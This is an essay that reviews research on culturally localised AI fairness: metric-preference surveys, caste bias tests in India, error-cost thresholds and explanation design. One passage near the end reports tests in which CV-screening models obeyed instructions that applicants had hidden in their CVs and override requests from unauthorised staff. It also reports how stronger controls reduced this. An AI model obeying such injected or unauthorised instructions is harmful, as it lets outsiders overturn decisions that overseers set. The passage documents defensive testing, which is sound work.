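In several existing models, people's outcomes depend on one another. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (2023) considers groups such as classrooms and hospital units, where the value each member receives depends on who else belongs. Its model can represent a conflict between forming the most productive groups and giving different types of people equal benefits. But because everyone in a unit shares its value equally, the model cannot represent a member whom the others exploit.

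*Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) connects parity metrics to social welfare functions, which combine individuals' welfare into one score, as the worst-off rule does in the couples example. These functions can provide a common basis for choosing between metrics, but someone must still decide what goes into each person's welfare.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* examines networks and rankings, and argues that fairness is a property of the whole system of interactions that produces an outcome. In hiring, for example, an employer may never hear of a candidate who has few contacts. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (2024) models a labour market in which discrimination can persist among equally qualified people.

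Fish and Stark come closest to formalising a relationship. Under their test, an outcome is blatantly unfair if a different one would have made both sides better off. The test needs no data on race or sex, but it has odd results. A firm can count as blatantly unfair for paying the low market wage to a candidate it correctly believes has poor alternatives. Small changes to the model can also create or remove the better outcome, which changes the result of the test.

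Fish and Stark borrow Anderson's idea that equals justify their actions to each other and that they take "mutual consultation" for granted. But in Fish and Stark's model, both parties already know and agree on which payoffs are acceptable, so they have nothing to consult about.

*Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) comes nearest to giving Ubuntu a decision rule, which it borrows from clinical ethics. The rule permits breaching an ethical principle if this will probably enhance communal relationships more. A system could apply the rule if it had estimates of the probabilities. But the rule appears to allow what Metz's doctor does with the organs. Metz rejected the maximising version of Ubuntu, which is the easiest to compute, as morally mistaken because it allows this.

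### Do the traditions converge?

Ahmad concludes that the traditions, despite their differences, agree on three points. Fairness is relational, because it depends on the right relationships as well as equal treatment. It is dialogical, because it emerges through "consultation, ritual, or story". It is situated, because moral reasoning depends on history and context. If this were right, designers would have a shared basis for a relational metric.

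The evidence that these traditions converge is slight. Ahmad gives most of them a paragraph or less, and Ubuntu appears only in the conclusion, as "communal solidarity", without a source. Ahmad also includes Western liberalism among the converging traditions, having just described it as a matter of individual rights and impartial procedure. Either not all the traditions converge, or it is hard to see why a Western metric would impose an alien morality.

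The relational category excludes little, since much other Western thought would also qualify. Ahmad mentions care ethics, and Anderson's equals, who consult and justify themselves to each other, easily meet the first two conditions. Aristotle held that it is worse to wrong a friend or a brother than a stranger. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) places the American philosophers Michael Sandel and Michael Walzer among the communitarians, alongside Confucian, Russian, Latin American and African thinkers. It finds that they all emphasize the relationship between individual and community, but argues that the African version is distinctive in joining solidarity to the dignity of each person. Birhane's relational family is broader still and includes Black feminist thought, the Russian critic Mikhail Bakhtin and complexity science.

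Traditions that agree relationships matter can still disagree about which relationships are right. Confucius praised the son who covers for his father, while the Quran requires people to testify even against their parents. Ahmad's Confucian surrogate would respect family hierarchy, which Anderson and the feminist critics of Ubuntu have reason to resist. The word "situated" also obscures a disagreement. Metz explicitly denies that values are right for a society because most of its members hold them, and he offers African ideas as insights for people elsewhere. Muslims who ground justice in God do not regard it as a local custom.

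The convergence claim would be little help to an employer considering an applicant whose uncle runs the department. Ibn Taymiyya would forbid the uncle to prefer a relative over a better candidate. Mencius's stories about Shun support arguments both for and against such a preference. Applying Metz's principle of family first would require judging whether the uncle was acting as a relative or as a manager.

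## Do people in different countries prefer different metrics?

Jurists and philosophers within every tradition disagree about fairness, so their texts are a poor guide to which metric most people in a country would choose. In *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders*, Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 people each in China, France, Japan and the United States which fairness metric they preferred. Each sample matched its country's mix of ages and genders. Earlier surveys on the choice of metric each had at most a few hundred participants, all from one country.

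### Four metrics and three decisions

Respondents read plain-language explanations of demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and what Sasaki and colleagues call quantitative parity. This last rule requires selecting the same number of people from each group, however many apply. Researchers rarely study it, but Sasaki and colleagues included it because it is close to affirmative action.

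Each respondent then considered three decisions. In the first, a sales company is hiring and has far more male than female applicants, and men have sold more on average in the past. In the second, a teacher wants to give an art award for work that students did alone, but students whose parents are artists may have had help. In the third, a manager gives mid-year awards to a mostly male staff, although the women have tended to sell more by the end of the year. Respondents rated each metric for each decision, then picked one metric or asked for a different rule.

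The choice of metric matters a good deal in the hiring case. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply for 20 jobs, and 45 of the men and 5 of the women would sell well. Quantitative parity gives 10 jobs to each sex. Demographic parity gives 16 to men and 4 to women. If the recruiter could identify the good sellers and hired only them, equal opportunity would give 18 to men and 2 to women.

Country influenced the answers more than any other attribute in the survey. Equalized odds was the most popular metric overall in China, though the favourite varied with the decision. Quantitative parity was the most popular in France, and equal opportunity was the most popular in Japan and the United States. Many Japanese respondents rejected all four metrics for the art award, apparently because they thought a student's parents should not be considered.

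Gender made little difference, though men leaned slightly towards demographic parity and women towards equalized odds. Followers of a country's main religion made similar choices to non-religious people in that country, while people who shared a religion but lived in different countries often chose differently. The survey provides little evidence about Islam or Hinduism, since the full sample included only 118 Muslims, 92 of them in France, and 19 Hindus. It provides none about Ubuntu, since it covered no African country.

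The American answers were fairly similar to the Japanese answers but not to the French ones. Sasaki and colleagues had expected France to resemble the United States, and China to resemble Japan.

### How many respondents understood the metrics?

Respondents also took an eight-question test with four answer choices per question, and the analysis included only people who got at least four questions right. That left 512 people in China, 241 in France, 496 in Japan and 284 in the United States. The French result is therefore based on less than a quarter of the French sample, and the remaining respondents may no longer match the population in age and gender.

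Even on this test, someone who guessed every answer had about an 11% chance of passing. If everyone either understood the metrics perfectly or guessed at random, about 40% of the French respondents who passed were guessing, compared with about 12% of the Chinese. Real people fall between those extremes, but the French and American figures are probably the least reliable.

The test was also easier to pass for people who understood quantitative parity. Two of the eight questions were about it, so someone who understood only that rule and guessed the other six answers had a 47% chance of passing. French respondents may have preferred quantitative parity because it was the one rule that many of them could follow. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that it is the easiest to understand and that some people may have answered at random. Another reason to doubt the preference is that French respondents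 agreed with all four metrics to about the same degree when rating them, and quantitative parity stood out only when they had to pick one.

The English wording in the published questionnaire also gives the wrong definition for demographic parity, which it calls "Equal Ratio". It uses the definition of quantitative parity instead, although the worked example beside it is correct. If American respondents saw this text, some may have confused the two metrics.

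The share of respondents who chose the same metric for all three decisions ranged from 30% in the United States to 40% in Japan. Random choice among five answers would produce only 4%, so most of the answers were probably not random. The shares are still low for identifying a nation's idea of fairness. A person can have good reasons to want one rule for jobs and another for art prizes, but people's answers on the two workplace decisions were hardly more similar to each other than to their answers on the art award, and in France and the United States they were less similar.

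Results from smaller studies, mostly American, also vary with the type of decision. Sasaki and colleagues cite one study whose participants favoured demographic parity for predicting crime and skin cancer, and another whose participants slightly preferred equalized odds for assessing the risk of child maltreatment. A bank therefore could not safely infer its American customers' preferred metric from a survey about hiring.

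### Fourteen experts on what fairness means

A questionnaire with four metrics cannot show whether people would have described fairness in other terms. In *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) asked more open questions, interviewing 14 AI experts from 10 countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh, Mexico, Jamaica and New Zealand, for 45 to 60 minutes each.

The experts tended to describe fairness as equity of access and representation. One said that "you can't call it fair if people cannot even access it". Another complained about the conditions of workers who label violent material for AI companies, which no audit of a system's decisions would detect. Oguine and colleagues report that participants saw privacy as something families and communities negotiate together, whereas AI systems usually treat it as an individual's control over data. They call such differences between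 a global principle's intended meaning and its local interpretation "translation gaps".

The complaint about access can be expressed with a metric. Suppose a lender accepts applications only by smartphone. In a city of 1,000 adults, 200 apply and 100 get loans. In a rural district of 1,000 adults, 10 apply and 5 get loans. Half the applicants succeed in both places, so demographic parity holds, but 10% of the city's adults have a loan compared with 0.5% of the district's. An auditor would find this gap by counting residents instead of applicants. This is a serious criticism of how people use demographic parity, but it concerns who receives what, and a Western campaigner for rural credit could make the same criticism. The account of privacy is better evidence of a less individualist outlook.

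Interviews like these can show that an interpretation exists and explain the reasoning behind it, but they can't show how common it is. Oguine and colleagues say that their participants do not represent the cultures they come from. They identified 62 suitable people, and 17 agreed to take part. The interviewers also asked participants to define each value "based on your cultural context", which invites answers that stress difference. Both quotations about collective privacy come from one participant. The paper lists this person under Bangladesh, but they speak of Māori culture in the first person, so either the label is wrong or the example is second-hand.

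### Luck and merit in 60 countries

The largest body of evidence on fairness across cultures is about how people divide money rather than which metrics they prefer. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Each participant decided whether to share money more equally between two real workers, one of whom had earned six dollars and the other nothing. Some participants learned that a lottery had decided the earnings, and others that the more productive worker had won. A third group was also told about a lottery, but redistributing the money would use some of it up.

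Almås and colleagues distinguish three views. Egalitarians divide the money equally even when one worker did better. Meritocrats accept a gap that reflects performance but not one that reflects luck, and libertarians accept both kinds of gap. The researchers found that people in different countries disagree mostly about whether luck justifies a gap. The meritocratic view is most common in the West, though the other two have substantial support in many countries.

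Ingvild Almås, one of the researchers, sees "a significant contrast between Western and non-Western societies". *Luck or merit?*, AlphaGalileo's press release on the version that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in September 2026, reports that the merit-based view prevails mainly in democracies that are richer, more equal and more individualistic. These features tend to occur together, so the pattern does not show that individualism is the cause. Wealth also seems to matter within countries. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports that richer people are more meritocratic than their poorer compatriots.

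The country rankings, which appear in draft slides by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) also titled *Fairness Across the World*, also look less tidy than the averages. When a lottery had decided the earnings, Norwegians left the least inequality in place, followed by Canadians and the Dutch, but Jordan and Egypt came next, ahead of Switzerland and France. Germans and Spaniards accepted more inequality than Turks or Moroccans. Japan and the United States were close together near the middle, and the Chinese accepted the most. People in Egypt, Turkey and Jordan responded more than Americans did to learning that performance had decided the earnings.

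Participants in China left the lottery winner with more than participants in any other country did, which someone who expects collectivist societies to share more would not have predicted. However, the experiment is a limited test of that expectation, because the workers were strangers on an online labour platform, and an ethic that begins with duties to family may require little on their behalf. Bertil Tungodden, another of the researchers, also says in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that people in some cultures believe nothing happens by luck, because everything has a meaning. A participant who believes this may think the lottery winner was meant to have the money.

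These views do not imply a particular metric either. An employer who hired by drawing names from a hat would, on average, satisfy demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. A libertarian might accept the draw and a meritocrat would object, but none of the three metrics would show a problem.

### Fairness in childhood

If a sense of fairness appears in children everywhere, some of it may not depend on culture. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*, by McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues (2013), says that at about age four, children begin to give up rewards to avoid getting less than another child, and at about eight, they begin to do so to avoid getting more. *Reward type influences adults’ rejections of inequality in a task* notes that fairness develops in broadly similar ways in diverse cultures, but that the age at which it appears and the weight people give to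 merit or equality vary.

Tungodden and two colleagues repeated the money experiment with pairs of children as young as five to find the origin of the difference between Norway and China. Tungodden told Science Norway that Chinese five-year-olds accept inequality due to luck almost as much as Chinese adults do, while Norwegian children hardly accept it at all. But as the article describes the experiment, an adult decided whether to share the children's rewards, so it measured what adults think is fair for children, not what the children think. The adults' views may influence how children come to think.

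### Is it the West against the rest?

The surveys confirm that people in different countries disagree about fairness, so an auditor has no good reason to assume that American preferences hold everywhere. The surveys give much less support to the idea that the disagreement is between Western and non-Western views. Respondents in the United States chose the same metric as those in Japan and a different one from those in France. The 60-country study did find a broad difference over merit, but with large exceptions on both sides. That difference concerns rewards for performance, not whether people think of themselves as separate individuals.

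People within a country disagree too. Bechert and Osberg (2026) make this point about fair differences in pay in *Great Plains, Few Peaks*. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar division in two experiments with 1,193 people. Participants of every political leaning approved of an algorithm that treated demographic groups alike and condemned one that favoured historically privileged groups, but they disagreed about algorithms that favoured historically marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals rated these as highly as the neutral algorithm, while conservatives rated them as badly as the discriminatory one. For bail decisions, the disagreement was between racial minorities and the dominant racial group.

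Lima and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised. Telling participants that hiring or bail decisions were systematically unjust did not change their opinions of these algorithms. A national preference for quantitative parity, which has a similar purpose, could hide the same kind of disagreement.

### What a majority preference can settle

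The most popular metric in a poll with five possible answers may not have majority support. Even a majority's preferences partly reflect the rules people already live under. Fehr and Wu, in *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations*, argue that institutions can "activate, redirect and reshape" ideas of fairness. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that French respondents favoured equal numbers because affirmative action is common in France. If so, a French regulator who cited the survey to defend equal numbers would partly be citing the effect of earlier policy.

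Most moral traditions also don't equate fairness with popularity, and neither Metz nor a Muslim who grounds justice in God would choose a metric by vote.

Public opinion still affects whether a system can work. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, argue that people may distrust and reject a system they think is unjust, even if it meets its formal metric. The paper recommends that developers check both the metric and whether the people subject to the decisions think the system is just. The framework is at an early stage and still untested, but the second check is sensible because it could reveal problems that a metric would not, such as an insulting procedure or a missing option.

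A metric is not fair to everyone just because the majority prefers it. Suppose the 100 applicants to the sales company, 80 men and 20 women, voted on a metric, and each sex chose the one that gave it the most jobs. The women would vote for equal numbers, but the men would outvote them and choose equal opportunity, which gives men 18 of the 20 jobs. Equal opportunity might be the fairer metric, but the vote would not show that it is.

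## Which parts of a fairness test can be set locally?

The metric is only one part of a fairness test. An auditor must also decide which groups to compare, whose results to use as the benchmark, whether to count people or households, how bad each kind of error is, how large a gap to tolerate, and which data to test on. Communities could reasonably make each of these choices differently, but the right people to ask and the evidence they need vary from one choice to the next.

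| Part of the test | Who could set it | Evidence they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | Legislators, advised by the groups themselves | Which groups face discrimination locally |
| Benchmark | Regulator | Reliable population counts, or results for every group |
| Unit counted | Auditor, after asking the people counted | Who shares money, phones and homes |
| Metric | Legislators or regulator | What the decision is for, and what caused existing gaps |
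| Cost of errors | Patients, or a hospital ethics committee | How the people who would suffer each error rate it |
| Tolerated gap | Regulator | How far real needs or wishes differ, and how much rates vary by chance |
| Test data | Local researchers and the communities described | Whether local people recognise the cases as realistic |

### Groups, benchmarks and units in India

These choices matter a great deal in India, for example, because its social divisions, laws and records differ from those of the United States, where much of the research on fairness metrics began. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who worked with marginalised Indian communities, and studied news reports, policy documents and earlier research on AI in the country. They call conventional algorithmic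 fairness "West-centric" in its subgroups, values and methods. Their interviews identify kinds of unfairness that an outsider might miss, but do not show how common each kind is.

The most obvious gap in an American list of groups is caste, a hereditary system that ranks people from birth. Sambasivan and colleagues report that 17% of Indians are Dalits, whom the system ranks lowest, and 8% are Adivasis, members of indigenous tribes. Another 40% belong to the Other Backward Classes, an official category of disadvantaged castes.

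Law settles part of the choice of which groups to test. In India, affirmative action uses official lists of Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes, and a statute defines categories of disability. An auditor has a legal basis for using these groups, but they are broad. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) reports that India has more than 3,000 castes and subcastes. A test of the official groups could therefore miss discrimination against a single caste.

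Where records omit caste, an auditor has to ask people about it or guess from clues. Surnames often reveal it. Postcodes are less useful than in the West, because slums and expensive houses often share one. The same clue can also mean different things within India. An interviewee in Sambasivan and colleagues' study explained that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but marks its owner as the richest person in a village.

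Census figures are an alternative to the benchmark that Barcomb and colleagues criticised, the majority's performance. Seth and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states, then compared the characters' castes and religions with the census figures. The model over-represented dominant groups, and asking it for "a different" story helped inconsistently.

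However, a population benchmark needs a reliable count. Seth and colleagues put the Other Backward Classes at 35% of the population, not 40%. A system that gave them 37% of the roles in its stories would over-represent them if the true share is 35% and under-represent them if it is 40%.

The choice of unit to count can also cause errors. Hijras, members of a marginalised intersex and transgender community, may share a home, and a model that expects families may treat them as fraudulent or overlook them. Many apps identify a person by phone number, but Indian women often borrow phones. Some women also took out loans in the names of male relatives, to avoid what they saw as gender bias in credit scoring, and repaid the loans themselves. An auditor who counted individuals in the lender's records would attribute those loans and repayments to the men. To correct this, the auditor would have to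 find out who used and repaid each loan, because counting a different unit would not reveal it.

### Quotas as a fairness metric

Nearly everyone Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed suggested reservations as a technique for algorithmic fairness. Reservations are quotas of public jobs and university places for disadvantaged groups, and India's constitution provides for them. Like quantitative parity, a quota does not depend on how many members of a group apply, but it can give groups different numbers of places.

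Suppose a government office has 100 posts and 1,000 applicants, of whom 40 are Dalits. Demographic parity would give Dalits 4 posts. If the office follows Indian policy and reserves 15 posts for Dalits, and they win no others, 37.5% of Dalit applicants succeed, compared with about 9% of everyone else. Under New York's formula, the impact ratio for everyone else would be about 0.24, so the office would fail an American-style test with a threshold of 0.8.

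Sambasivan and colleagues note that quotas are legal and common in India, while the US Supreme Court has banned various kinds. A developer who sells the same hiring system in both countries therefore can't leave the quota setting to each customer's moral views.

Sambasivan and colleagues see a different idea of justice behind the quotas, contrasting Rawls's distributive justice with the social justice of B. R. Ambedkar (1891–1956), who led the movement against caste and whose ideas dominate Dalit politics today. They give the contrast only a few sentences and derive no metric from it. Rawls also gave priority to the worst-off, so a follower of either thinker could defend a quota. The clearer difference is that Ambedkar wanted to abolish the ranking of castes, an aim close to Anderson's relational equality. A quota changes who holds the posts but does not necessarily change how colleagues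 treat the people who hold them.

Ordinary users could also help choose the criterion. *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which 388 people inspected a loan model, marked its decisions as fair or unfair and suggested new weights for facts such as income and nationality. When asked how they had judged fairness, 26% mentioned whether the applicant could afford the loan, 16% equality of opportunity and 15% individual fairness.

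People from less individualist countries were more likely to check for equality of opportunity and sensitive attributes (20%, compared with 12% of the others). One would expect the reverse if equal opportunity appealed mainly to individualists. The evidence is weak, though, because 345 of the participants came from Europe and the researchers used each country's average individualism score instead of measuring participants' own views.

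### How much worse is one error than another?

The relative cost of errors is easier to turn into a rule. Take an AI surrogate that advises on do-not-resuscitate orders. Let p be the probability that the patient wants the order. Let C_FP be the cost of recommending the order for someone who does not want it (a false positive), and C_FN the cost of failing to recommend it for someone who does (a false negative).

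Recommending the order has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Not recommending it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The system should recommend the order only if the first cost is no higher than the second, which means:

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a wrongful order is three times worse than a missed one, the threshold is 75%, and if it is nine times worse, 90%. A patient with an 80% chance of wanting the order would therefore get the recommendation at the 75% threshold but not at the 90% threshold.

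Ahmad treats a wrongful do-not-resuscitate order as worse than a missed one because a missed order can still be corrected, but sometimes the patient's heart stops first. Resuscitation can break ribs, and a patient who survives may spend their last weeks on a ventilator they would have refused. How bad this is compared with an avoidable death is a moral judgement, and those who would suffer the error are best placed to make it. A hospital could ask patients on admission how they weigh the two errors, and use its ethics committee's ratio for those who gave no answer. This would be more precise than one ratio for a whole community, since members of the same congregation may disagree.

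Building the asymmetry into training, as Ahmad suggests, can produce the same decisions, but it distorts the probabilities. If a standard loss function weights false positives nine times as heavily as false negatives, a perfectly fitted model will output 0.5 for a patient whose true chance of wanting the order is 90%. A family who saw that number would think the system was guessing. Ahmad wants surrogates to tell families the probability that a recommendation matches the patient's wishes, so it would be better to train the model normally and apply the ratio afterwards, as a threshold.

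A high threshold can also disadvantage patients with poor records. Suppose one group has good records, and the system estimates a 95% probability that the patients in it who want the order do want it. Another group has poor records, so the system estimates 60% for everyone in it. At a threshold of 50%, the system recommends the order for everyone in the second group, including those who do not want it. At 90%, it recommends the order for no one in that group, even those who want it, and equal opportunity fails. A hospital that changes the ratio should therefore recheck the error rates in each group.

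### How large a gap is acceptable?

If 30% of the patients in group A and 15% of those in group B want a do-not-resuscitate order, a perfect predictor would recommend orders at those rates. The gap of 15 percentage points would fail Ahmad's 5% audit limit, if that limit is in percentage points.

To reduce the gap to 5 points, with 100 patients in each group, the hospital would have to introduce at least 10 errors. It could withhold the recommendation from 10 people in A who want the order, recommend it for 10 people in B who do not, or make five errors of each kind. If a wrongful order is nine times as bad as a missed one, these options do 10, 90 and 50 units of harm, so the least harmful way to pass the test is to disregard the wishes of 10 people in group A.

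This puts Ahmad's proposal in tension with its own warning about "moral homogenization". Ahmad also asks for audits that distinguish bias from real differences, which suggests a possible solution. A hospital could investigate a 5-point gap instead of treating it as a failure.

Even then, the number would need to suit the size of the hospital. If 30% of patients in both groups wanted the order, random samples of 100 patients from each group would still differ by at least 5 percentage points nearly half the time. In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) use a 10% limit to test language models and say explicitly that it is not a universal boundary of fairness.

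A defender of the 5-point limit can reply that mistrust or poor communication may have produced the 15% figure. If so, a surrogate that reproduced the patients' recorded wishes would perpetuate the hospital's failure.

An audit could test this explanation with the "moral metadata" Ahmad proposes, a record of who started the conversation about resuscitation, in what language, and whether an interpreter or relatives were present. Suppose 25 of the 100 patients in group B had a full conversation in their own language and 7 of them wanted the order, while only 8 of the other 75 did. Their rate of 28% is close to group A's 30%, which suggests that poor communication explains most of the gap. If the rate in group B were about 15% with or without such a conversation, a real difference in values would be more likely.

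Patients who get good conversations may differ from the rest. For stronger evidence, a hospital could offer an interpreter and a longer discussion to a random selection of patients and compare their answers with everyone else's. It could also ask patients for their reasons, since "I want every chance to live" and "I think you would stop looking after me" lead to the same decision but call for different responses.

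Mistrust is harder to address than a language barrier because it may be justified. A patient who refuses an order because they expect neglect still does not want it, and the surrogate should respect that while the hospital works to earn their trust. Forcing the rates to match would override the patient's wishes without making the hospital more trustworthy.

### Local test data

A system can pass every test if the data leave out the people it fails. Sambasivan and colleagues report that half of India's population lacked internet access, mainly women, rural communities and Adivasis. Interviewees also worried about apps that let users mark unsafe areas, because middle-class users tended to mark Dalit, Muslim and slum neighbourhoods, which could bring heavier policing there. Testing such an app on its own users' reports would only confirm their prejudices.

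Local data can be unrepresentative too. One company adapted a Western facial recognition system for Indian police by retraining it on photographs of film stars, who are overwhelmingly light-skinned and conventionally attractive.

Researchers have since built several test sets for India. *IndiCASA* (2025) covers caste, religion, disability, gender and socioeconomic status. Nair and colleagues wrote 39,150 prompts in English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, in which Indian technology workers and graduates ask what salary to expect, what raise or counter-offer to seek, or what to charge for freelance work. The prompts in each pair differed only in one detail of identity, such as caste, religion or living in a village. Across nine models, the recommended figures differed by an average of 20.2%.

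Sarvam 105B, a model developed in India, had the largest average gap, 37.9%, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest, 8.1%, so local development did not guarantee equal treatment. But Sarvam's ranking of the groups changed considerably from prompt to prompt, so part of its gap may be general instability. Claude Opus 4.7 had an average gap of only 12% but ranked the groups most consistently. Over a career, a small gap that always hurts the same people may do them more harm than a large gap that hurts different groups at different times.

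In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) put surnames from inside and outside the Scheduled Castes and Tribes on otherwise identical CVs. They found no significant overall difference in how four models scored or shortlisted the CVs, although some individual pairs received very different scores. This result differs from that of Nair and colleagues but does not contradict it, because Nair and colleagues stated each person's identity outright and used other models and another task.

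Indirect cues can matter more than names or labels. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) describes people by their habits or appearance, such as wearing a *janeu*, a sacred thread associated with Brahmins. It then asks questions that can be answered only by relying on a stereotype, so the correct response is that there is not enough information to tell. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (complete agreement with the stereotype), eight open-weight models averaged 0.60 for caste, the worst of six categories. Giving the models five worked examples cut the average for gender, region, religion and socioeconomic status to 0.04 or less, but only cut caste to 0.23. An auditor who tested only surnames could easily miss this bias.

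Vedula and colleagues had 10 people in India check the caste cues, while 100 people from around the world checked the other cues. This is better than relying on the researchers' own assumptions, but ten workers on an online platform can hardly represent the half of the country that Sambasivan and colleagues found to be offline.

A test that only counts good and bad outcomes would miss some differences. In an example from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), Gemini described a successful entrepreneur named Sunita Kamble as a Dalit woman who ran a sustainable packaging company. When the surname was Sharma, Gemini described the founder of a venture-backed health-technology firm. Both women succeed, so the test would show parity.

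Other countries also have local test sets, and Barcomb and colleagues recommend South Korea's KorNAT as a model. Not every local test measures fairness. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* describes questions about Indian languages and culture, with grading criteria from experts in each field. A model could answer all of them correctly and still advise Dalits to ask for lower pay.

Local people may also disagree about the correct answer. *Sima AIunty* (2026) reports that five models judging marriage profiles favoured matches within a caste and gave lower ratings as the distance between castes grew. *Sima AIunty* treats this as bias. A matchmaking company could reply that many of its customers want a partner from their own caste and that the models have adapted to local values. But Ambedkar, who was also Indian, thought marriage between castes was the real remedy for caste.

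### Has anyone built ethics middleware?

Ahmad's ethics middleware would store many of these choices as settings. A log would record every change to an ethical setting, and each change would need approval before it took effect. Each model would also come with a "Moral Assumption Statement", a short note on the ethical trade-offs in its design. For the surrogate above, the note might record that the system treats a wrongful order as nine times worse than a missed one, that the ethics committee chose this ratio after interviewing patients, and that a gap of 5 points between groups leads to an investigation.

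AI surrogates are still hypothetical, so the closest systems come from other fields. Roy and colleagues built a layer for CV screening that separates the job requirements and screening rules from the permissions that determine who may change a rule or approve an exception. Exceptions can include affirmative action, so the layer could in principle apply a quota.

Tests by Roy and colleagues show why permissions matter. Without them, a manager could reverse an ethics committee's decision by typing a sentence. With weak controls, the models followed about 65% of requests from staff who had no authority to override the rules, and about 96% of instructions that applicants had hidden in their CVs. With better controls, these figures fell to 1% and below 6%. Some requests still got through because Roy and colleagues put the rules in the model's prompt. Ordinary software could apply a numerical threshold,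 such as 0.9 for resuscitation orders, without relying on a language model to follow it.

*AMBEDKAR* (2025) describes a method that steers a language model's word choices as it generates text, and reports that this reduced caste bias in several models. Like middleware, the method acts on a model's output. But its designers chose its aim, "constitutional alignment", in advance, so it is more a way to enforce one national standard than a set of local options.

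India also has a procedure for choosing settings. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government body, has published a fairness standard with three steps: assessing the risk of bias, choosing metrics and thresholds, and testing (*Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, 2025). *Nishpaksh* (2026) presents a web-based tool that carries out these steps and sets thresholds according to context. Its developers tested it on the COMPAS data about American defendants, which contain no information on caste.

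Middleware can change a threshold or a tolerated gap fairly easily, because these are applied after the model makes its prediction. Middleware cannot correct a loan record that names the wrong borrower or supply data about people who were never online. Sambasivan and colleagues warn that localising a model's fairness alone "can be window dressing" where its makers are far removed from the communities the model affects. A lender could carefully choose its caste categories, its quotas and the weight it gives each type of error, and still receive no applications from a village without internet access.

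## Should explanations differ between cultures?

People turned down by a system usually want to know why. Ahmad's ethical localisation covers explanations as well as parameters, so a lender might explain the same refusal differently in Lagos and in Seoul.

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, advise designers to ask who needs an explanation, what they need explained and how to deliver it. For a loan refusal, the recipient could be the applicant or the whole family. The reason could be a trait of the applicant (carelessness with money), a situation (a lost job), a rule (a minimum income) or a duty to others (the lender's duty to its savers). The lender can write one line or a full page, in a formal or friendly tone, and can choose whether to answer questions afterwards. It can change the tone without affecting what the applicant learns, but giving a different reason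 can easily affect it.

### Who takes part in the studies

Researchers in explainable AI try to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviewed 206 studies from 2012 to July 2022 that tested such explanations on users. In 193 of them (93.7%), the researchers showed no awareness that culture might affect the results. Only 107 studies gave the participants' country or region, and 87 of those (81.3%) had only Western participants. Even so, 63 of the 87 drew conclusions about users or people in general.

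Some recent work has the same problem. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI: The Elaborated Explanations that People Prefer* (2026) describes a test of loan explanations on 15 native English speakers from a pool covering six Western countries. The participants found a fuller explanation more useful than a bare one 69% of the time.

The reliance on Western samples matters more if people in different cultures want different explanations, and Peters and Carman suspect that they do. Psychologists have found that people in individualist countries tend to explain behaviour by a person's beliefs, desires or character, while people in collectivist countries refer more to roles, norms and circumstances. For example, an American might say that a man robbed a bank because he was greedy, and a Korean might say that he did it because he was poor. Yet 183 of the 206 studies (88.8%) tested explanations that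 cite factors inside the AI system, and only seven considered social rules, contexts or functions. None compared users' responses to the two kinds of explanation.

Findings about how people explain each other's behaviour may not apply to software. If a loan model uses household income, Peters and Carman would class an explanation that cites it as internal, because income is one of the model's decision factors. A psychologist would treat the same income as a circumstance of the applicant. An explanation can therefore count as internal while giving the kind of reason that people in collectivist countries are supposed to favour.

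The psychological evidence also doesn't divide neatly between East and West. *Culture and Causal Cognition* describes the classic contrast, in which Americans attend to a person's dispositions and East Asians attend to the interaction between person and context. But researchers at the University of the Philippines found that performance on tests of thinking style did not follow this division, and that Filipinos closely resembled Slovaks. *Not That Important Why You Did It* (2025) accepts that people in interdependent cultures rely more on the situation to explain behaviour, but argues that the cause matters less to them when they assign blame.

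### Comparisons between countries

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 compare explanations across countries. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) similarly notes that few studies directly compare what people in different cultures want from AI in general.

The most relevant study is *The Influence of Content and Explainability*, by Said, Kang and Potinteu. It tested a GPT-4-based chatbot on 297 people in Germany and South Korea, varying the contextual information the chatbot gave. Koreans trusted the chatbot more than Germans did, and participants trusted it less on contested topics such as migration than on health or entertainment. The effects of country, topic and contextual information also depended on one another. However, the conference abstract gives no effect sizes and too little detail for a designer to work out what to change for Korean users.

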